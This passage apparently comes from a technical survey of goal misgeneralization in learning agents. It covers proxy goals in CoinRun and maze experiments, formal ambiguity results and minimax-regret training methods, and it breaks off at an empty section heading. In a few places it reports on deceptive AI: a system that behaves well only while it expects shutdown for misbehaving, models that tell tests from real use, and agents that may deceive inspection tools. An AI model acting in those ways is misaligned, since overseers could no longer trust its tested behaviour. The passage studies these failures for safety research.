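*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) extended the definition from reinforcement learning to any system that learns. A system's goal has misgeneralized if the system still has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the system doesn't need to represent a goal internally or want anything.

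In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at the start. In training, a partner often visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following and lost more and more points, although it could observe each loss and could have used that to change course. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This failure of capability did less harm, because an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1.

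The agent's own progress can cause the shift. In a grid game, an agent earns points for apples, loses points when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early on, but this agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training did contain evidence about the intended goal, because it had earned points for apples but never for shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the game after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

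A model can pick up the wrong goal from examples, without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then computed an expression. When the user asked for 6 + 2, the model first asked "What's 6?" The examples were consistent with both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask at least one question before answering".

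It can be hard to tell whether a model's goal misgeneralized or was wrong from the start. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation applies. If the training included few harmful questions, the model may have learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first. If those raters preferred informative answers to harmful questions, the model did what its feedback rewarded.

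### What a limited training set hides

Training may also leave uncertainty about how the environment works. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent with a limited training set cannot be sure which environment it is in, even if it sees the complete state at every step.

In one experiment, an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. It loses a point for each wrong guess and must then guess again. The picture determines the label, so an agent that knew all the labels would need neither memory nor randomness. A standard training method therefore produces a policy that always gives the same label for the same picture. This works perfectly on the training pictures, but when the policy is wrong about a new picture, it keeps repeating the same wrong guess.

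*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), an article for general readers, describes the same problem in mazes. An agent that sees the whole maze from above may still misjudge a turn in a new maze. If it then hits a wall, it keeps running into that wall.

Many labelling rules fit the training pictures but disagree about new ones. Each rule is a possible environment, and the agent cannot tell which one it is in until a guess fails. Ghosh and colleagues therefore model what the agent faces after training as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which only the environment's identity is hidden. Each environment M has probability P(M | D) in this POMDP, where D is the training data. They call it an epistemic POMDP because what is hidden depends on what the agent had a chance to learn. If the prior distribution over environments is right, a policy's average reward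 in this POMDP equals its expected reward when it is used after training.

Suppose that, for a new picture, "coat" has probability 0.8 and "T-shirt" 0.2. We can compare three policies by how many wrong guesses they make:

- Always guessing "coat" is right at once with probability 0.8, but otherwise it is wrong forever.
- Guessing "coat" and then "T-shirt" makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. This policy needs memory.
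- The best memoryless policy guesses "coat" with probability ⅔ and "T-shirt" with probability ⅓ each time, and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average. These probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2.

A standard method gives the agent no reason to try another label, because the agent's first guess is always right on the training pictures.

The policy that does best in new environments may do worse than another policy in every training environment. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. Looking through the windows of each enclosure succeeds 95 per cent of the time in every zoo. The robot can also read a hand-drawn map, and with enough training it reads every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if the robot misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the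 windows.

The LEEP training method approximates the epistemic POMDP with several policies. Each policy trains on its own random sample of the training levels and is penalized for disagreeing with a combination of them all. With four policies and 200 training levels, LEEP scored clearly higher on new levels than a standard method in three of four video games, and about the same in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, the standard method eventually did worse on new levels than its policy had before training, while LEEP avoided this decline. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) applies a similar idea to planning. The planner treats an unknown shift as a change to some part of a causal model, and keeps a joint belief about the current state and the shift.

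The same approach could be used for goals. After training on CoinRun, "touching the coin gives the reward" and "reaching the right-hand end gives the reward" both fit the data. A policy that allowed for both would touch the coin on its way and go on to the end if the level continued. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping all the learned functions that fit the training data and asking a human when the functions disagree. They warn that a system that acts only when all the functions agree may be too cautious, while one that averages over them depends heavily on the chosen prior.

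### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl and colleagues give conditions under which training can fail to determine which goal the agent learns. Let U be the training goal, Ũ another goal, and S the set of distributions the agent trains on. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if the same policies are optimal for both goals under every distribution in S. The goals diverge substantially if, under some distribution, every policy optimal for Ũ is far from optimal for U. In CoinRun, U is reaching the coin, Ũ is reaching the right-hand end, and S contains only levels with the coin at that end.

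An agent's goal misgeneralizes, by their definition, if two conditions hold:

- Under every distribution in S, its policy is optimal for U.
- Under some new distributions, its policy is optimal for another goal Ũ but far from optimal for U.

Requiring the policy to be optimal for Ũ excludes agents that simply stop working in new situations.

Their Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may produce any agent whose policies are optimal for U under the distributions in S. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent goal Ũ, the method may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralizes. The proof constructs such an agent:

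1. Take an agent whose policy is optimal for Ũ under every distribution, inside or outside S.
2. Under the distributions in S, any policy that is optimal for Ũ is also optimal for U, because training is ambiguous between them. The agent therefore does as well in training as any agent could.
3. The training method may produce any such agent, so it may produce this one.
4. Because the goals diverge substantially, there is a distribution under which this agent is far from optimal for U. That distribution must lie outside S, since the agent is optimal for U everywhere in S.

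Since the agents in this model always know which distribution they face, better sensors would not prevent the failure.

The lemma shows that the failure is possible but not how likely it is. In practice, it can also happen when two goals earn nearly, but not exactly, the same reward in training, because a real training method stops before the policy is perfect. For example, collecting keys and opening chests are different goals even in training, yet the agent still learned to put keys first.

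Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to honesty. Suppose developers train a system to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, the labels fit both "give the correct answer" and "give the answer the engineer would give". The two goals lead to different answers when code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, so the system may learn either one. If the engineer does make mistakes in training, and the system can learn to predict them, the stated goal is wrong. Under some assumptions about the task, every fully capable agent then gives the engineer's answers, including the mistaken ones.

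### What could favour the intended goal

Lemma 1 assumes that training does not favour any agent over others that perform equally well, but real training methods usually do. The tendency of a model and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well is called inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues repeated training from different random starts, and the agents learned the same proxy goal each time. In CoinRun, the bias favoured "go right". Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy depends on simpler features or provides rewards more often, as collecting keys does compared with opening chests.

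If designers understood these biases well enough, they could choose a model and training method that made the intended goal easier to learn. But the biases vary between setups. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained agents to reach coloured objects in mazes, but found that shape usually mattered more.

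Designers can also remove the ambiguity by adding training levels where the goals require different actions. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues let it appear anywhere in a region around that corner, and the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. Minimax regret, the subject of the next section, is one way to give more weight to levels that expose a proxy goal.

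Designers could also look inside the agent. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result covers training methods that judge agents only by their behaviour. Two agents that behave identically in training may work differently inside, and a method that examined their computations could prefer one of them. But Langosco and colleagues' experiment with the permeable wall shows how inspection can mislead. Anyone who examined only the critic would have noticed that the coin didn't affect its value estimates, but would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. Shah and colleagues add that if designers use inspection tools to select agents, they may end up with an agent that deceives the tools as well.

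### Why capability survives when the goal does not

In CoinRun, an agent that cannot jump over obstacles keeps losing reward, so training corrects its jumping. But its reward in training is the same whether it heads for the coin or for the right-hand end of the level, so training never corrects an agent that pursues the wrong one.

There are related, more general theorems about causal models, which describe which variables influence which others and therefore what would happen if one were changed. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision, is told how its environment has shifted, and earns a reward that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The shifts include fixing a variable at some value, or doing so with a given probability. If the agent chooses optimally under all such shifts, then for almost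 all tasks of this kind, one can reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences its reward from its choices alone.

A simple example shows how choices can reveal a probability. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly predicting "rain" or "dry", and it rains with probability p. With probability q, someone replaces the day's weather with a dry day. The chance of rain is then (1 − q)p, and an optimal agent switches its prediction from "rain" to "dry" when this falls to ½. If we raise q from zero and see it switch at q = 0.375, then

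p = 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

In their proof, Richens and Everitt similarly look for the mixtures of shifts at which the best decision changes. If the agent isn't quite optimal, the reconstructed model is only approximate. When the agent's shortfall is small, the model's error is roughly proportional to it.

They also prove a converse, that anyone with the complete causal model can work out the best policy for any goal that depends on its variables. A model of CoinRun that helps an agent reach the coin would be just as useful for reaching the right-hand end or avoiding both. An agent's knowledge of how the world works therefore doesn't determine its goal. The agent in the proof of Lemma 1 can have a perfect causal model and still pursue Ũ.

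Their proofs assume that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, which excludes most tasks with several steps. Friedl and colleagues mention a partial extension to such tasks by Ceriscioli and Mohan in 2025. In the same year, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result for agents that see the whole state and receive a goal as an input. The goals are temporal-logic formulas with up to n steps, such as "reach A, then B". Suppose that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine each transition probability P of the environment with an error of at most

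√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = ½ and δ = ½, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 101 and at most 0.01 when n = 10,001. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned such a model, because its choices can be optimal without revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

The separation between model and goal is especially clear in these agents, because the goal is an input that can change between tasks while the transition probabilities stay the same. But the theorems assume agents that already succeed across many shifts or goals. They don't show that ordinary training produces such agents, or that the CoinRun agents had learned a causal model.

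### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation, because its past behaviour may not reveal what it expects to happen there. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its goal is the best average outcome for its patients, and it has correctly learned how well each treatment works on them. Forty per cent of the patients have good blood pressure. Of all patients, 20 per cent have both good blood pressure and a good outcome under A, compared with 40 per cent under B.

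Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that gives them good blood pressure. The data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond to either treatment with good blood pressure. A could therefore succeed in 20 to 80 per cent of all patients, and B in 40 to 100 per cent. In one model that fits the data, A would succeed in 20 per cent and B in 80, while in another, A would succeed in 80 per cent and B in 40. The system may have learned either model, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

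Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a decision exactly when its highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of some other decision. The observer is more likely to be able to do this if the new condition was already common in training. For example, if 90 per cent of patients in training had good blood pressure, and all of them did well under B but only half did under A, B would succeed in at least 90 per cent of all patients and A in at most 55 per cent, so the observer could be sure that the system won't choose A.

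Prediction is even harder if the observer doesn't know the goal either. Bellot and colleagues allow for an agent with a proxy goal, but Friedl and colleagues point out that this works only if the proxy stays correlated with the intended goal after the shift. In CoinRun, the two goals were no longer correlated after the shift.

Safety tests also use observed behaviour to predict behaviour elsewhere. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. Once a model can tell the two apart, good behaviour in a test may be compatible with several goals that would lead to different behaviour in real use. Shah and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an AI system pursues an unwanted goal but behaves well as long as it expects that bad behaviour would get it shut down. In training, it would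 look exactly like a system with the intended goal.

### Goals from earlier training

Behaviour outside training can still follow a pattern. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of three colours and four shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents each trained on one object. The other 96 began as copies of these and then trained on a second object, which for some was the same as the first. Each stage lasted three million steps, with only the target object in the maze.

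The researchers then placed each agent in 276 test environments, one for each pair that could be drawn from 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. They ran each environment 100 times and recorded which object the agent reached first. No training maze had contained two objects, so training had not determined which one an agent should choose.

To test whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. The difference between two objects' scores determines how likely the agent is to choose one over the other. Scores calculated from three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though no reward had required them.

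These preferences depended on the whole course of training. Agents still valued features of their first object after training on the second, even if the second object lacked them. If both objects shared a feature, such as colour, agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of two such objects could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

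Further training may not correct a wrong goal. If pursuing that goal already earns a high reward in the new training environments, the agent has little incentive to learn the intended one. The agent may then pursue the wrong goal again in situations that the new training didn't cover.

The 89.73 per cent figure comes from predicting some of an agent's choices from its other choices outside training, so the agent must first be tested there. Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, by representing those preferences with a few numbers and simulating how each training stage would change them. The method fitted the preferences of 298 agents well, including agents that had trained with a distracting second object in the maze, and it also worked for kinds of training history that it had not been fitted to. All of these agents were small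 networks in simple mazes, so the results don't show whether a few numbers can describe the goals of larger systems.

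## Training a policy against its worst environment

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just a few training levels changed what the agents learned, but the researchers already knew which levels to add. A designer who hasn't noticed the proxy goal can't do this by hand. She can instead let a second program, the adversary, choose the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning that its result falls furthest short of the best possible one. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but a lot when it is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

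### Letting an adversary choose the levels

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the approach. The designer describes a family of levels but leaves some features open, such as the positions of a maze's walls, and a program fills them in. Dennis and colleagues compare three ways of filling them in and match each to an older rule for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown.

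Drawing the open features uniformly at random, a form of domain randomization, matches Laplace's rule of treating all cases as equally likely. But random walls rarely form a real maze, so the agent gets little practice with hard levels. An adversary that minimizes the agent's return, meaning its total reward, matches Abraham Wald's rule of judging each option by its worst outcome. This adversary can wall off the goal. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule avoids this problem. No policy can reach a walled-off goal, so every policy has zero regret on such a level and the adversary gains nothing by building it.

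Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return in a level, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates regret by training a second agent, the antagonist. The adversary builds a level, and both agents play it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the first agent's average return. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this estimate, and the first agent learns to reduce it. As the first agent masters the easy levels, the adversary has to build harder ones.

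Dennis and colleagues also prove that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret selects such a policy, provided that the rewards clearly separate success from failure. Suppose every success earns between 0.8 and 1 and every failure between 0 and 0.1. A policy that succeeds wherever it can has a regret of at most 0.2 in any level. A policy that fails in even one solvable level has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so it can't minimize worst-case regret. Minimax regret therefore finds a dominant strategy, in the sense used earlier for computed strategies, if there is one.

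Most tests of the approach have used mazes and simple games, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists it as one way to build training environments for language models that reason step by step.

### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use minimax regret against goal misgeneralization. They sort levels by whether training there would ever penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy goal:

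- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.
- In a C-distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the intended goal.

We can call the C-distinguishing levels "separating" levels. A maze with the cheese in the corner is not separating, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is usually separating, unless walls cut the cheese off completely, because then no policy can do better than any other.

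Suppose separating levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets in use, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. Returns are scaled between 0 and 1. For now, the policy can see which level it is in.

### The two theorems

Training rarely finds the very best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what can go wrong with a policy that comes within some small amount ε of it. Their Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy with these properties:

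- Its average return in training is within ε of the best possible.
- It is optimal for the proxy goal in use.
- Its average return in use, measured by the intended goal, is more than βC below the best possible.

The proof constructs such a policy. In each separating level, the policy follows a behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal but loses more than C. Such a behaviour exists by the definition of a separating level. In every other level, it follows any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal and loses nothing. Separating levels make up a share α of the levels in training, and the policy loses at most 1 in each, so its average loss is at most α. In use they make up a share β, and the policy loses more than C in each, so its average loss is more than βC.

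For example, suppose separating levels make up 1 per cent of training and 90 per cent of use, and the policy loses at least 0.8 on each. Its expected loss is at most 0.01 in training and at least 0.72 in use. A designer who stops training once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible can't rule this policy out. Like Lemma 1 in the previous section, the theorem shows only that misgeneralization is possible, but it doesn't require the two goals to be exactly tied in training.

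Theorem 2 concerns minimax regret. Let the worst-case regret of a policy π be

G(π) = max over all levels θ of (best return in θ − return of π in θ).

If G(π) is within ε of the lowest value any policy can achieve, then π's average return for the intended goal is within ε of the best possible, whatever mixture of the levels it is used on.

The proof relies on the policy being able to observe which level it is in. A single policy can therefore act optimally in every level and have zero regret, so the lowest possible value of G is zero. Any policy whose G is within ε of zero has regret of at most ε in every level, so its average regret is also at most ε, however often each level occurs.

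With ε = 0.01, the expected loss in use is at most 0.01 instead of 0.72 or more. The policy from Theorem 1 doesn't qualify, because its regret is at least 0.8 in some levels, and the adversary can concentrate on these no matter how rare they were in the original mixture. The proof doesn't refer to the proxy goal, so the designer doesn't need to know what it is. If the adversary is imperfect and only finds levels whose regret is within η of the greatest, the bound becomes ε + η.

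Conversely, a policy that is within ε of the best return under every mixture of levels has a worst-case regret of at most ε, because one such mixture consists entirely of the level where the policy's regret is highest.

### What the guarantee requires

The adversary must be able to produce separating levels. If a level generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, no choice among its levels will expose an agent that just runs to the right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect simulators and learned models of the world to provide a wide enough range of levels in many cases. Where they don't, the designer needs another protection, such as having the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

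The reward must also be correct in the separating levels. This is hard to ensure, because a designer is most likely to make mistakes in rare situations that she didn't have in mind when she wrote the reward. If her formula also rewarded the mouse for reaching an empty corner, the adversary would train the mouse to go there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future research. They also argue that more capable systems should make better adversaries, so the method may improve as AI does. But a better adversary would enforce the reward just as thoroughly if it were wrong.

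Even with a correct reward, low regret, meaning a small shortfall from the best possible return, doesn't show that a policy does more good than harm, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Suppose the best possible return is 1 and the policy earns 0.9. If the return without an agent would have been 0.2, the policy is a large improvement, but if it would have been 0.95, the designer should have left the agent switched off. Marklund and colleagues therefore propose comparing a policy with what would happen if nobody deployed it.

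### Experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze of 13 by 13 cells.

| World | Intended goal | Usual training level | Separating level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese placed at random |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
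| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

One experiment varied the share of separating levels in the training mixture from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested each policy on levels from the generator of separating levels. It compared domain randomization, which draws every training level from the mixture, with two regret-based methods.

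The first method, prioritized level replay (PLR), stores 4,096 levels, keeping those with the highest estimated regret. At each step it either draws new levels from the mixture and estimates the agent's regret in them, or trains the agent on stored levels. The second method, ACCEL, works the same way but also makes small random changes to levels the agent has just trained on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could produce near copies of a separating level but couldn't turn a usual level into a separating one.

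The researchers ran both methods with two measures of regret. The practical one subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has achieved in the level. The other uses the exact best possible return, found by solving the maze, which is feasible only in worlds as simple as these.

With domain randomization, the mouse misgeneralized until separating levels made up about 10 per cent of the mixture in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1 per cent in Cheese on a Dish. Below these thresholds, it did well in the usual levels and competently pursued the proxy goal in the others. With PLR and ACCEL, the mouse learned the intended goal in Cheese in the Corner when separating levels made up 1 per cent of the mixture, and some versions of these methods needed fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to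 one level in 100,000. PLR with the practical estimate was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods.

The adversaries achieved this as the theory predicts. In almost every setting, they trained the mouse on separating levels much more often than those levels occurred in the mixture. They could not do this when the mixture contained none, unless the researchers let ACCEL's edits change the position of the cheese or the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL could then fill its store with separating levels. The designer therefore doesn't have to supply separating levels if the adversary can generate them.

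Longer training is a possible alternative, since it should reduce ε. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1 per cent of separating levels, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing when the researchers trained it for more than 200 million steps. With smaller shares of these levels, even after 1.5 billion steps it didn't perform as well as most regret-based methods did after 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long per training step, so extra computation alone doesn't explain their advantage.

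Regret-based training also reduced the effect of inductive bias. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse's input contained six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. With one copy of each, domain randomization was fairly robust even when separating levels were rare. Adding copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to misgeneralize but had little effect on the regret-based methods, PLR and ACCEL.

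### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. The estimate is reliable only if the agent has done well in a level at least once. A separating level has only three chests, so a mouse that spends its time collecting keys is unlikely to open them all quickly by chance. Suppose the best possible return is close to 3, but the mouse has never earned more than 1 and now earns 1 on average. Its true regret is nearly 2, but the estimate is zero, so the adversary discards the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL suffered more than PLR because it can search more freely, so the biased estimates misdirected its search more.

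*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) estimates regret from the critic's predictions of future reward. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a level. Partway through, the mouse reaches a position where the critic predicts 0.8, then goes the wrong way. A better policy could have gone to that position and continued from there for a return of at least 0.8, so the regret is at least 0.5. This reasoning is exact if the level is deterministic, the critic is accurate and later rewards are not discounted. The older estimates favour levels where the agent has already done well.

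In mazes where the agent sometimes had to fetch a key to open a locked door, PLR did extremely badly with the older estimates but beat all the other existing methods with the new one. Mead and colleagues also built a generator that constructs each maze as the agent explores it, so it can learn which parts made the level difficult. The generator's advantage grew with the size of the maze, but training took about four times as long.

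Mead and colleagues tested whether agents could solve new mazes, not which of two goals the agents had learned. Their estimate may still miss some separating levels. A critic can overestimate the value of a level that has no solution, so they give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. A separating level that a proxy-seeking agent has never solved would also score zero.

Other recent methods avoid estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by "learnability", which is p(1 − p) for an agent that solves a level with probability p. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds. This is a sensible way to build skills, but it could overlook a proxy goal. Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner and never reaches cheese that lies elsewhere. Levels with the cheese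 elsewhere would correct it, but their learnability is zero because the mouse never solves them, even though its regret there is as high as possible.

Even with accurate regret estimates, the guarantees of Dennis and colleagues apply only at an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, and nothing ensures that training reaches one. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) gives the first method in this field with a proof of convergence. The adversary assigns a probability to each level on a finite list and shifts probability towards levels with high regret. A bonus for spreading the probability out keeps it from concentrating on a single level, and the adversary learns much faster than the agent.

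Under some technical assumptions, this method finds a policy that no small change can noticeably improve. A very different policy might still have a much lower worst-case regret, so the proof doesn't establish the condition that Theorem 2 requires. Monette and colleagues also used a different version in practice from the one in the proof. In a maze test where they could calculate regret exactly, that version strongly outperformed the other methods on each policy's worst solvable levels.

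### Why maximizing the worst return can fail

Letting the adversary minimize the agent's return would be simpler, because it wouldn't require estimating the best possible return. This works in principle if some policy earns the full return in every level, since only such policies achieve the highest worst-case return. It can fail when the best possible return varies between levels.

Suppose the best possible return is 0.3 in level A and 1 in level B. A policy that earns 0.3 in both has the best possible worst case, because no policy can earn more in A. The agent has no reason to improve in B, although its regret there is 0.7. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy with the best worst case may earn no more in other levels than in the levels the adversary selects. If the set contains a maze where walls cut off the cheese, every policy has a worst-case return of zero,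 including one that always runs to the corner.

The researchers tested this by changing PLR and ACCEL to look for levels with low returns instead of high regret. In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes made up about 80 per cent of the stored levels for most training mixtures, whereas about 18 per cent of the usual levels were unsolvable when first generated. The mouse received so little reward that it didn't even learn to do well in the usual levels.

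### When the policy can't see which level it is in

Theorem 2 assumes that the policy sees which level it faces, so one policy can be optimal in every level. In the two-door example, the agent cannot see which door hides the prize, so no policy is optimal in both levels. Someone who knew where the prize was would always win, but the best chance of winning that a policy can guarantee is ½, by flipping a coin. The worst-case regret is therefore at least ½, however long the agent trains. Always opening the left door is a best-effort strategy, but its worst-case regret is 1, so the coin flip is better under minimax regret.

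Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their bound to such cases. For a given mixture of levels, they define the irreducible regret as the lowest average regret that any policy can achieve using only what it observes. Let m be the lowest possible worst-case regret over the whole set, and let r be the irreducible regret of the mixture that the agent meets in use. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of m then falls short of the best average return in use by at most

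ε + (m − r).

This is because the policy's average regret in use is at most m + ε. Every policy has an average regret of at least r, so at most m + ε − r is due to the policy itself.

An unavoidable loss in one part of a set of environments weakens the guarantee everywhere else. Suppose a set contains the two doors and many ordinary mazes that the agent can fully see. The doors make m equal to ½. If in use the agent meets only the doors, with the prize equally often on each side, r is also ½ and the guarantee is as strong as before. If it meets only mazes, r is zero and the policy may lose as much as ½ + ε. With ε = 0.01, the bound in our earlier example still rules out a policy that loses 0.72 on average, but it allows one that loses 0.5 on average by pursuing a proxy goal.

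### How irreducible regret stalls training

The same problem can prevent an agent from learning in levels where it could improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with T-shaped mazes that resemble the two doors. The agent gets a reward of 1 for turning the right way and −1 for turning the wrong way, but it can't see which way is right. It can do no better than guess, so its average reward is 0 and its regret is 1. The set also contains ordinary mazes, where the reward is at most 0.9 and the regret can't exceed that. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent rarely practises on the others.

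Learnability wouldn't solve this problem, because an agent that guesses between two options succeeds half the time, and that success rate gives the T-shaped mazes the highest possible learnability score.

Beukman and colleagues refine minimax regret by solving a series of games:

1. Find a policy with the lowest worst-case regret, along with the levels that the adversary chooses against it.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour after every observation history that can arise in those levels.
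3. Remove those levels and play the game again with the rest. The agent may change its behaviour only after other histories.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the adversary has chosen every level.

The final policy provably still has the lowest possible worst-case regret over the whole set. Each round either lowers the greatest regret among the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged. With the T-shaped mazes, the first round settles the agent's guess, and the next round trains the agent on ordinary mazes.

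"Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design" compares its algorithm, ReMiDi, with PLR in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The agent sometimes sees which lever is correct and sometimes has to guess. The correct lever earns 1, or 10 if the agent had to guess, and a wrong one loses the same amount. When the agent has to guess, even the best policy has a regret of about 19.7. When it can see the answer, a policy that always pulls a wrong lever has a regret of only 2, so an adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose levels where the answer is visible. Both methods guessed correctly about one time in 64. The two policies are equally good by minimax regret alone, even though ReMiDi always chose correctly when the answer was visible and PLR was effectively still guessing.

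Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to have a lot of irreducible regret. They report that such regret hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well in every level and methods use rough estimates of regret. They expect it to matter more as the estimates improve and the environments become more complex. ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories can arise in which levels. They could compute this exactly in their test environments, but a designer often can't.

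Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement of this kind could address the weakness in their bound for partly visible levels. This can work only if the agent's observations distinguish the levels it meets in use from those with high irreducible regret. If every level it meets in use has two doors with the prize behind the left one, the refined policy still picks a door at random and wins half the time, although always opening the left door would win every time.

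## Checking a finished policy against the whole set

Training against an adversary doesn't show how well the finished policy does in its worst environment, because the adversary may never have found that environment. A designer who has a model of every environment in the set can check the policy in each one after training. Checking usually takes far less computation than finding a policy, and the result doesn't depend on how she found the policy.

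### Why checking is easier than finding

A policy with finite memory amounts to a finite-state controller, a machine with a fixed number of memory nodes. The current node and the latest observation determine how likely the controller is to take each action and to move to each node. Once the designer fixes the controller, there are no choices left to make. The environment's state s and the controller's node n determine how likely each next pair is, so the pairs form a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The expected total reward from a pair is

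V(s, n) = R(s, n) + Σ P(s′, n′ | s, n) V(s′, n′),

where R(s, n) is the expected reward of the next step and the sum runs over all possible next pairs. These are ordinary linear equations, one for each pair.

In the button game, the agent can alternate between A and B, starting with A. Its controller has two nodes, "press A next" and "press B next". Let x and y be the expected number of further presses from the first and second node, respectively. If A is the working button, x = 1 + y/2 and y = 1 + x, so x = 3. If B is the working button, x = 1 + y and y = 1 + x/2, so x = 4. The agent therefore needs four presses on average in its worst environment.

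A finished controller acts the same way after the same history in every environment, so the designer can solve the equations for each environment separately. For the ten environments of 16 states discussed earlier, a search may have to cover about 10¹² joint states, but checking a controller with four nodes requires solving only ten Markov chains of at most 64 states each. The check doesn't show whether a better policy exists, a question that is undecidable in general for POMDPs.

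### Using the check to improve the policy

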